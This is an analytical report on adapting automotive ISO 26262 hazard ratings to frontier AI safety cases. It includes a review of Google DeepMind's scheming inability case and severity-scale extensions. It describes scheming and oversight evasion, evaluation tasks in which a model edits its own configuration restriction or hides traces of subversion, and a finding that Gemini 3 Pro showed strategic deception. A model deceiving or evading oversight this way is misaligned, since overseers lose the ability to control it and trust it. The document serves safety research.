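# Applying automotive hazard ratings and ASIL decomposition to frontier AI safety cases

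## How do car makers rate hazards, and what is a frontier AI safety case?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as airbag controllers or power steering. The International Organization for Standardization published the standard in 2011 and revised it in 2018, and car makers and their suppliers use it widely. Engineers rate each hazard and use the rating to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), which determines how rigorous the safety work must be. They may later split a demanding safety requirement into two independent, redundant requirements with lower levels, which is called ASIL decomposition.

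In a safety case, the company responsible for a system sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that people can use the system safely for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and some developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) now include them in their safety policies. Those developers have no agreed way to rate the hazards that a safety case must address. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that frontier AI could use an equivalent of the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), though it notes that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels. Whether an equivalent would work depends on the details of the automotive method.

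### Finding the hazards

Car makers rate hazards in a step called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers do this at the concept stage, when they know what a system should do but have not yet designed its hardware or software. Analysts at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center carried out a HARA of a generic steer-by-wire system for NHTSA, the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. In normal driving, sensors in a steer-by-wire car read the driver's steering and a motor turns the front wheels, with no mechanical connection between those wheels and the steering wheel.

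Work begins with the item, which is the standard's word for the vehicle function under analysis. The analysts draw a boundary around it and list what it does and what it exchanges with the rest of the car. For steer-by-wire the list came to 24 functions, from sensing the torque on the steering wheel to storing data. A different item gives different hazards, even for the same job. Becker, Brewer and colleagues, in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, compared steer-by-wire with electric power steering, in which a motor helps the driver but a steel column still joins the steering wheel to the road wheels. They found six hazards for steer-by-wire and four for power steering, with three in common. Total loss of steering was not among the four, because a driver whose power assistance cuts out can still steer by muscle. (The column could break, but ISO 26262 does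 not cover purely mechanical failures.)

Next the analysts look for malfunctions. The Volpe team applied seven guidewords, such as "loss of function", "incorrect direction" and "locked function", to each function. For the torque sensor, these three describe a sensor that reads nothing, one that reads the torque backwards, and one that reports the same torque whatever the driver does. The team found 138 malfunctions, of which 84 could endanger someone. The others were harmless, such as a sensor taking readings more often than it needs to. The team also used a second method, which starts from unsafe controller commands instead of malfunctions, and merged the two sets of results into six vehicle-level hazards. One is loss of control over the car's sideways motion, or loss of steering, which counts as a single hazard however many component faults could cause it.

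Analysts rate each hazard in combination with the driving situations in which it might occur, because losing the steering, for example, matters a great deal in some places and hardly at all in others. Each combination that could hurt someone is called a hazardous event. The Volpe team described situations by speed, type of road and whether pedestrians were present. After it dropped impossible combinations, such as 130 km/h in a car park, 14 situations remained.

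### Severity, exposure and controllability

Each hazardous event gets three ratings. NHTSA reproduces the standard's classes, which the table below puts side by side.

| Class | Severity (S): how badly people would be hurt | Exposure (E): how often the situation arises | Controllability (C): how well people could still avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
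| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

The standard offers the Abbreviated Injury Scale as a way to define severity more exactly. This medical scale runs from 0 (no injury) to 6 (the worst grade). An event is S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 5 or 6, and S2 if it falls short of S3 but carries more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 3 or above. Only harm to people counts, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) notes that the standard excludes property damage, including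 damage to the car.

Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the steering fails. E4 covers situations that can take up more than 10% of driving time. The analysts don't estimate the failure rate, because at the concept stage there is no design whose failures they could count, and because the resulting ASIL will determine how hard the engineers must work to make the failure unlikely. For many common situations, they can take exposure values from standard tables. Schildbach mentions several, including a set from the German Association of the Automotive Industry.

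Controllability concerns an average driver who is fit to drive and has ordinary training. Passengers and people near the car count too, if they could get out of the way. The formal definition also allows for "external measures", which are things outside the item that reduce the harm, such as a crash barrier.

### Reading off the level

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a level. A result of QM (quality management) means the event needs ordinary quality control and no ASIL.

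| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The ASIL can be found by adding the three class numbers, S + E + C. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM. If any of the three is zero, the event gets no ASIL. Schildbach states the rule in this form, and it agrees with every cell of the table.

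The sum also shows a judgement built into the table, that a change of one class counts the same anywhere in the table. A drop in exposure can therefore cancel a rise in severity. ASIL A covers both a probably fatal crash that nobody could avoid, in a situation that almost never arises (S3, E1, C3), and a light injury that most drivers could prevent, in an everyday situation (S1, E4, C2). Only one of the 36 combinations reaches ASIL D.

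### One fault in several places

Loss of steering shows how much the situation matters. These are some of the ratings that the Volpe analysts gave it for NHTSA:

| Situation | Likely result | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 100 to 130 km/h | Car rolls over | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Motorway, 130 km/h or more | Car rolls over | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | C |
| City street, below 40 km/h, pedestrians present | Car hits a solid object | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
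| Car park or driveway, below 40 km/h, pedestrians present | Car hits a pedestrian slowly | S1 | E4 | C2 | 7 | A |
| Car park or driveway, below 40 km/h, no pedestrians | Nobody is hurt | S0 | E4 | C1 | no ASIL, as S is 0 | QM |

The fault is the same in all five rows, but its level ranges from the top of the scale to the bottom. Parking and motorway driving at 100 to 130 km/h have the same exposure class, E4, so exposure doesn't explain the difference in their levels. Parking is rated lower because the car does less damage at that speed and the driver has a better chance of stopping it. Driving above 130 km/h, in the second row, is rated lower than driving at 100 to 130 km/h because drivers spend less time at that speed, and the crash was already in the highest classes for severity and uncontrollability.

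A milder steering fault is rated QM in the car park, even with pedestrians present. A steer-by-wire car has to simulate the feel of the road, so its steering wheel can give the driver misleading feedback. On the motorway at 100 to 130 km/h, the analysts rated this fault S3, E4, C1 because the crash could kill but a driver would very probably keep control. Those ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. In the car park they rated it S1, E4, C1, which adds up to 6 and gives QM, reasoning that the driver would stop.

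These numbers rest on judgement, so two competent teams could differ by a class on some of them, though they sometimes agree. *Development of ECU Hardware for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)* (2016), a Japanese steering supplier's account of its own power steering, also rates an error in the system's output as C3, because it interferes so much with driving.

### From the level to the engineering

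After rating a hazard in every situation, the analysts keep the worst result. Loss of steering is therefore an ASIL D hazard, even if it is harmless in an empty car park. They then set a safety goal for the hazard, which is a top-level requirement on the vehicle. For loss of steering, the goal is that the steer-by-wire system must prevent it under all operating conditions. A goal has the same level as the hazard it covers, or the highest level if it covers several. The Volpe team covered its six hazards with five goals, three of them at ASIL D.

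Engineers then break each goal down into requirements that they can assign to parts of the system, and each requirement inherits the goal's level. Schildbach describes this inheritance as running through the whole standard. A requirement that serves several goals gets the highest level among them, and so does the hardware or software that carries it out. The steer-by-wire study derived 81 requirements. The final level determines which design and testing methods the engineers must use. They may lower a level only by decomposition, which requires two sufficiently independent parts that can each meet the parent requirement.

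Analysts must rate the item as though it had no internal safety mechanisms, such as fault detection, a backup or a warning light. Taking these into account would make the rating circular. Suppose that a steer-by-wire car has a clutch that reconnects the steering column when the electronics fail. An analyst who gave credit for the clutch would conclude that the driver can still steer, rate the event as easy to control, and assign a low level or none. The clutch would inherit that low level, so engineers could build it to an ordinary standard, even though the rating had assumed that it would work when someone's life depended on it. If the analyst rates the item without the clutch, the clutch inherits the level required for the hazard it is there to prevent.

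The NHTSA study follows this rule. It left fault mitigation and driver warnings about faults out of the hazard analysis because both are part of the design's response to other malfunctions. The study also covers cars that keep a steering column and clutch as a backup, but it still rates loss of steering on the motorway C3. It did count failures of the backup as possible causes of a hazard, so a safety mechanism can add causes to the analysis but cannot lower a rating.

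The definition of controllability does allow for crash barriers and other external measures. The hazard rating therefore depends a good deal on where the analysts draw the boundary of the item, because the same safeguard may count if it lies outside the boundary but not if it lies inside.

### What a frontier AI safety case contains

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that a plant was safe by showing that it followed design rules, and critics argued that this gave them little reason to think about the safety of the whole plant. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, and readers should presume it unsafe until the argument persuades them. The developer usually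 writes the case before a major decision, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI and divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It illustrates these with an invented example. The scope is a model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account, while an AI assistant watches for breaches of the usage policy and reports them to staff. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is an "inability argument" that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below certain red lines of capability. The evidence consists of test results, expert advice on where the red lines belong, and reports from outside testers.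 The case lapses once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, and the developer must then write a new one. The example is only a sketch, and the paper does not claim that a real case along these lines would be sound.

The AI safety case starts from an objective stated as a probability of harm, which somebody would have to estimate. A car maker's hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) gives no such probability, only a level of rigour for the work that follows.

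Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are their company-wide policies for managing severe risks. OpenAI has approached safety cases through training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. Two months later, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards at each stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

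The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) sets out the institute's argument that such cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for models with offensive cyber capabilities.

Some safety engineers have criticized this work. Feakins and colleagues object that most frontier safety cases researchers have sketched so far defend a finished model by pointing to tests that found nothing seriously wrong with it. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because no test flight crashed. In established practice, the safety case reports the outcome of a long process that begins by identifying hazards and assessing their risk, which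 is the step a HARA would provide. AI developers' closest current equivalents are Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which Feakins and colleagues compare to integrity levels. The comparison is limited because those levels depend on what a model can do, whereas an ASIL applies to a hazardous event, and so to a particular situation.

Westover (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He opposes plans that would require a company to stop development until outside auditors accept its safety case. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In his view, auditors would rely on unprincipled judgement, companies would be under heavy pressure to continue, and dangerous models would probably be approved. Fixed classes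 and a public table might leave less room for unprincipled judgement, provided that the classes are meaningful for AI models. If they are not, the table would make the approval of a dangerous model look more official.

### Two running examples

We test this on two deployments. In example A, a software company gives access to its repositories to a coding agent, a model that can read, change and run code with little supervision. A typical hazard is a destructive or insecure change to the code. The hazardous event is the agent making that change while it can write to software that customers depend on. The company knows who uses the agent and what it can reach.

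In example B, a developer offers the public chat access to a frontier model, and one user is trying to make a biological weapon. The hazard is that the model gives this person real help. It becomes a hazardous event when the person has the intent, skill and material to use that help.

Example A is fairly close to a car with a faulty controller. Example B is hard to fit to the method even before it is rated, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. Schildbach notes that the standard excludes both malicious attacks and the dangers of a system working as intended. Long (2026) observes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety assurance in general tends to concentrate on intended use and leave adversaries aside. A model that correctly explains a laboratory technique to the wrong person has not malfunctioned in any ordinary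 sense, though the developer can treat the failure to refuse as the malfunction. But refusal training is also a safeguard inside the model, so it earns no credit under the rule on internal mechanisms, and the analysis of example B should start from a model that answers everything. Human reviewers in example A may earn credit if the company draws the boundary of the item around the agent, with its own staff outside.

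Two obstacles affect both examples, though B much more than A. The first is that a frontier model has no fixed operating domain. Long points out that assurance normally starts from an operational design domain, the stated conditions for which engineers designed the system. The Volpe analysts could cover driving with 14 situations, but Buhl and colleagues expect frontier models to usually be deployed widely, with many users free to use them for open-ended tasks. The second obstacle is that there is no complete list of the ways a general-purpose model can fail. Even for steering, with 24 functions, the Volpe analysts warned that their list of 138 malfunctions was not exhaustive. For frontier models, Feakins and colleagues find it unclear which hazardous events a developer should look for at all.

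## What happened when outside reviewers rated a Google DeepMind safety case this way?

In April 2026, six outside reviewers rated a frontier AI safety case by severity, exposure and controllability, the three factors that car makers use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the deployment called for very rigorous safety work and that the case fell short of it. They did not assign an integrity level, but this appears to be the most direct published attempt to rate a frontier model's hazards using the automotive method.

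### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend. The case covers internal deployment, where the company's own staff use the model.

The case is an inability argument, in which Phuong and colleagues claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it tried. They expected such harm to come mainly from sabotaged code, sabotaged research or bad advice to decision-makers. For any of these, they argued, a model would need both basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use details of its own deployment, and stealth, which is the ability to evade oversight. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most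 skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so they reasoned that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human.

The researchers then tested for both capabilities, with eleven tasks for situational awareness and five for stealth. In a typical awareness task, the model can finish its assignment only if it notices a restriction in its own configuration file and changes it. One stealth task requires the model to do something subversive and then remove the traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both sets. The argument would have worked even if the model had lacked just one of the capabilities. The researchers expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

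### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. A case consists of claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. Reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step might fail. A finished case should have no unanswered defeaters, apart from residual doubts whose risk somebody has assessed and accepted.

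Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, then the team carried out a six-week structured review. The whole round took about four person-months. The team had experience in system safety, machine learning and AI evaluation, though some members had not worked on safety cases before.

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind. Mary Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, but otherwise the team relied on public documents. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had much closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and non-public evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Without such access, Barrett and colleagues could not always tell whether Google DeepMind had skipped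 an analysis or had done it and not published it.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. Google DeepMind did go on to use the argument when it assessed a later model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for the same tests, in which Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found that this model was substantially prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company used the argument to discount this worrying result, even though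 it described the approach as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

### The rating

The reviewers found severity the easiest factor to rate, although the case never defined "severe harm" and they had to set their own threshold. They judged that outcomes such as worldwide disruption of Google's services and help with making a biological weapon would rank at the top of any recognised severity scale.

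Exposure depended on whether "internal deployment" covers all of Google or only Google DeepMind, but the reviewers called it substantial in both cases. If it covers all of Google, the model could reach a company of 185,000 employees whose products serve billions of people. Google DeepMind is smaller, but it builds frontier AI.

Controllability was the hardest rating to settle. Scheming is covert by definition, so people have little chance to notice it and step in. The case relied on default human oversight without specifying who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. Barrett and colleagues also found the comparison with human employees weak, because a model works faster than a person and can produce more than anyone has time to read, and many copies of it may fail in the same way. They concluded only that nobody could assume controllability was high.

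Together these findings suggested high criticality, the reviewers' term for how much rigour a safety case needs. They judged that a similar profile under ISO 26262 or the aviation software standard DO-178C would trigger the strictest requirements, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

### Why it did not produce an ASIL

The reviewers described each factor in words without assigning classes. Severity is clearly S3, but "substantial" exposure could be E3 or E4, and "uncertain" controllability could be C2 or C3. The class numbers therefore add up to between 8 and 10, which corresponds to anything from ASIL B to ASIL D. A cautious analyst would choose the higher class each time and arrive at D, which the reviewers' comparison with the strictest requirements also suggests. But a company that preferred B could use the same description to justify it.

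The reviewers used exposure in a different sense from ISO 26262, so choosing classes would not have been enough. In ISO 26262, exposure means how often the dangerous situation arises, whereas Barrett and colleagues looked mostly at how many people and systems the model could affect. If a model touched software used by billions of people, but did so only once a year, its exposure would be low by the automotive definition and high by theirs.

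Their treatment of oversight also departs from the automotive rule that safety mechanisms inside the item earn no credit. The reviewers drew up their own model of the deployed system, whose eleven components include the safety monitors, the person who gives the AI its tasks and the person who reviews its work. If that whole system is the item, a strict HARA would ignore all of this oversight, however good, and controllability would probably be C3. If the people who review the AI's work are outside the item, their performance matters and someone has to measure it.

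The largest difference from a HARA is that Barrett and colleagues rated the deployment as a whole rather than each hazardous event. They traced several routes to severe harm and judged how plausible each was, but they did not rate each route's severity, exposure and controllability, so they had no rated event from which to derive a requirement. Their many recommendations, such as testing the whole deployed system and collecting evidence on how well human reviewers perform, came from the defeaters and would have been the same without the rating.

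A rating this coarse would also be of little use for the running examples. Example B, the public chat model misused by someone seeking a biological weapon, would be rated high criticality, just like the Gemini deployment. Example A, the coding agent inside one software company, would get firmer answers because the company can say what the agent can reach and who approves its changes. In a similar scenario from the reviewers, a coding agent makes a plausible change, a human approves it, and the change later causes a major outage. The reviewers judged that this would require neither stealth nor situational awareness, so even a perfect result on Google DeepMind's tests of those abilities would be little evidence that example A is safe.

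### What the rating was good for

The rating did show which facts were missing. To rate severity, reviewers need to know what counts as severe harm. To rate exposure, they need to know who uses the model and what it can reach, and to rate controllability, they need to know who can intervene.

Barrett and colleagues compared the case with the documents that normally accompany one in other industries, and found these gaps:

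- The case did not define the system. It was unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and human overseers.
- The hazard assessment consisted of three threat models in narrative form, with no argument that the list was complete.
- There was no numerical target for reducing risk and no criticality class, so nobody could say how strong the evidence needed to be.
- The tests were not tied to particular safety requirements.
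- There was no estimate of the risk left over after safeguards.

It is hard to say how many of these problems the rating itself uncovered, because the reviewers had already noted many of them as doubts on first reading. The more experienced reviewers spotted them most easily. Rating may be more useful to a developer writing a case, who would have to define these terms before claiming a class, than to an expert reading one.

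The reviewers also used the high rating as a standard for judging the evidence. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the particular skills the tests measure, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks were variations on the configuration-file problem, and only two of the five stealth tasks gave meaningful support. They added that for systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing a system from the outside cannot establish alone. The verdict did not depend much on the exact rating, though, because weak support for the central claim would be a problem at ASIL B as well as at D.

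### Google DeepMind's response

Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. The version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that the reviewers used described its capability levels for misalignment as illustrative and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind updated the framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, six days before the review appeared, so the update cannot be a response to the published review.

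The new version fills some of the gaps. It sets a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, the company will periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from high-risk internal deployments. These assessments may consider the scope of the deployment, the likely consequences of misalignment and how well the safeguards work. Those factors overlap with exposure, severity and controllability, but the framework does not divide them into classes or combine them by a rule. The company accepts that the assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, calls the definition of the new level notably vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

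### Would another team give the same ratings?

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess criticality individually before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. But they published only the team's joint rating, so readers can't tell how much the six members differed. The best recent evidence on whether such ratings are repeatable comes from automotive hazard ratings.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models against 3,000 HARA records that certified safety engineers had produced in workshops for industrial car projects. All the records concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force or torque when it should not. Only the situation varies, including the road, the weather, the speeds and the positions of other road users. A model receives the situation and has to describe the hazardous event, then rate its severity, exposure and controllability,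 which together determine the ASIL.

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They gave each model three worked examples with every case, and tested it with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning first, for a total of 18 combinations of model and prompt. For comparison, they wrote a simple set of fixed rules. One rule assigns S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

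The table shows how closely each approach matched the engineers on 1,000 test cases, measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, the F1 score combines how often the model was right when it chose that class and what share of the true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Rating | Fixed rules | Best model | Model and prompt combinations that the rules beat, out of 18 |
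|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 |

The models came closest on severity, where a crude rule about speed already does fairly well, and did worst on controllability. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h at a city junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated it S3, E4 and C1, choosing C1 because the driver has room to react, which gives ASIL B. The model agreed on severity and exposure but chose C3, which raised the rating to ASIL D.

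The models also made the more dangerous error of rating events too low. When given only worked examples, they assigned QM (no ASIL) to 14.9% of the events that engineers had placed at ASIL A, B or C. This rose to 41.0% when the models had to write out their reasoning first. A developer that asked a model to rate its hazards could therefore get a well-argued explanation for a rating that was too low.

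These scores measure agreement between models and engineers, so they are only indirect evidence of whether engineers agree with each other. The models may have reasoned badly. They may also have lacked conventions the engineers shared, such as where to draw the line between E3 and E4, which three examples could not convey. Newer models, or models trained on the records, might do better.

Wu and colleagues report that two engineers reviewed each record independently and agreed about 90% of the time, with a senior colleague settling the rest. The paper does not break this figure down by severity, exposure and controllability, and the review also covered written items such as the safety goal. If the 90% applied to each of the three ratings, and disagreements were independent, two engineers would match on all three about 73% of the time. They would agree on the ASIL somewhat more often, because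 different combinations of ratings can give the same level.

Even 90% is probably higher than two teams would reach if they started from scratch. The engineers were checking ratings that a workshop had already produced, which makes agreement easier, and they had practised together on the definitions and on difficult cases. They were also judging a single fault in precisely described situations, whereas the reviewers of the Gemini case had to decide what the system was, who was using it and what would count as severe harm. A fairer test for AI would give several teams the same written description of a deployment, such as example A, and compare their ratings before the teams discussed them.

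## Can severity classes be stretched to cover catastrophes?

The severity scale in ISO 26262 stops at S3, the class for life-threatening and fatal injuries, so an event that killed a million people would get the same rating as a crash that kills one. This matters little for cars, because a single crash rarely kills more than a few people. The lack of higher classes does change the result for example B, in which someone seeking a biological weapon misuses the public chat model. Suppose an analyst rates a successful attack S3, then E1 because hardly anyone has the intent, skill and material to use the model's help, and C3 because the victims could do nothing to avoid it. The sum is 7, so an attack that could kill thousands would get ASIL A, the lowest ASIL.

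The scale also measures only bodily injury. In example A, a coding agent at a payroll software company might delete customers' records. Nobody is hurt, so the event is S0 and gets no ASIL, whatever it costs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes two similar losses, neither blamed on AI. In 2012 a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital's loss would be S0, and so would the CrowdStrike outage unless the analyst could identify someone it physically harmed.

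### Thresholds for severe harm from AI

Legislators and AI developers have already had to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several listed things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing weapons such as chemical ones, so the definition fits example B closely. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people. According to Barrett and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in early 2026, used the same figures as California's final version.

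OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It published this version in April 2025 with *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a replacement is on the way. But on 1 September 2026, two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still using the framework to rate its Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

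The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to choose a threshold themselves, and drew on the New York law and a risk assessment scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). An early paper on AI safety cases by Clymer and colleagues, which Feakins and colleagues quote, gives another pair of figures. The last column below divides the lowest amount of money in each definition by the lowest number of people.

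| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| NPSA's level for severe harm | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds | £10 million |
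| Barrett and colleagues | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| Clymer and colleagues | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars | $1 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $100 million |

A severity scale that covers both human and financial losses needs an exchange rate between lives and money, and the rates these definitions imply differ by a factor of a hundred. The definitions were probably not meant to set such rates, though, and some of them count injuries along with deaths.

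Of these thresholds, only the NPSA's can be used to rank catastrophes, because it is one level on a longer scale. An incident that kills 60 people and one that kills 60 million both exceed California's threshold. A developer that wants to use automotive-style hazard ratings needs to add severity classes above S3.

### One class for every tenfold rise in deaths

A simple extension adds one severity class each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. S3 then covers one to nine deaths (and life-threatening injuries, as before), and S4 covers 10 to 99. For *N* deaths, the class is 3 plus the whole-number part of log₁₀ *N*. The analyst still adds the exposure and controllability classes to this number, and a sum of 10 still gives ASIL D. The standard has no level above D, so sums of 11 or more also give D.

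| Severity | Deaths | Sum with E1, C1 | Sum with E1, C3 | Sum with E4, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 1 to 9 | 5 (QM) | 7 (A) | 10 (D) |
| S4 | 10 to 99 | 6 (QM) | 8 (B) | 11 (D) |
| S5 | 100 to 999 | 7 (A) | 9 (C) | 12 (D) |
| S6 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 8 (B) | 10 (D) | 13 (D) |
| S7 | 10,000 to 99,999 | 9 (C) | 11 (D) | 14 (D) |
| S8 | 100,000 to 999,999 | 10 (D) | 12 (D) | 15 (D) |

The extension corrects the absurd result for example B, but hazards soon reach the top rating. Thousands of deaths, the point at which OpenAI's definition begins, is S6. If nobody can control the event (C3), the sum is 10 even at the lowest exposure, E1. Every uncontrollable hazard on that scale is therefore ASIL D, and the level no longer shows which is worse. A developer could cut exposure from E4 to E1, lowering the sum from 13 to 10, and the rating would still be ASIL D.

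Better controllability can still help a little at S6, where nine of the 12 combinations of exposure and controllability give D, leaving out the zero classes. From S8 upwards, all 12 do. Only a zero class can then lower the level, such as E0, which means that the situation is too improbable to consider. A developer that wanted a lower rating would therefore have a strong incentive to argue for E0, and the dispute would be about whether the situation can be ignored rather than how likely it is.

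California's threshold allows lower ratings, since 51 deaths is only S4, and an uncontrollable S4 event at the lowest exposure gets ASIL B. So whether a catastrophe always gets ASIL D depends partly on which definition the developer uses.

A developer could also restore the order among its worst hazards by ranking them by the sum itself or by adding levels above D. But someone would first have to specify what additional safety work a sum of 13 requires compared with a sum of 10.

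### How far apart should the classes be?

Tenfold spacing is an assumption, though it is common in risk scales. A British government risk-scoring form that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published has five economic scores, each ten times the last, from millions of pounds to tens of billions. A chart in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) has an axis for deaths that runs from one to 10,000 in tenfold steps. Neither scale was designed to be added to exposure and controllability classes.

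The spacing of the severity classes matters because severity and exposure are added together. In the automotive table, one class of severity counts for exactly as much as one class of exposure. If a step in exposure also represents roughly a tenfold difference in how often the situation arises, then tenfold steps in deaths make the sum track the expected number of deaths. An event that kills 1,000 people gets the same total as one that kills a single person but arises 1,000 times as often. That rule is defensible, but many people think one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate fatal accidents. They would want narrower severity classes, so that the severity rating rises faster with the number of deaths.

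Wider severity classes would keep the ASILs distinct over a larger range of death tolls. With a hundredfold rise per class, S3 covers one to 99 deaths, S4 covers 100 to 9,999 and S5 covers 10,000 to 999,999. An uncontrollable event with 5,000 deaths and the lowest exposure then gets ASIL B instead of D, and one with 500,000 deaths gets C. Those levels look too low for events of that size, and only the width of the classes has changed. A developer that could choose the spacing after seeing its hazards could get almost any level it wanted, which is a good reason for a standards body to fix the spacing in advance.

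### Severity categories for a code-generating model

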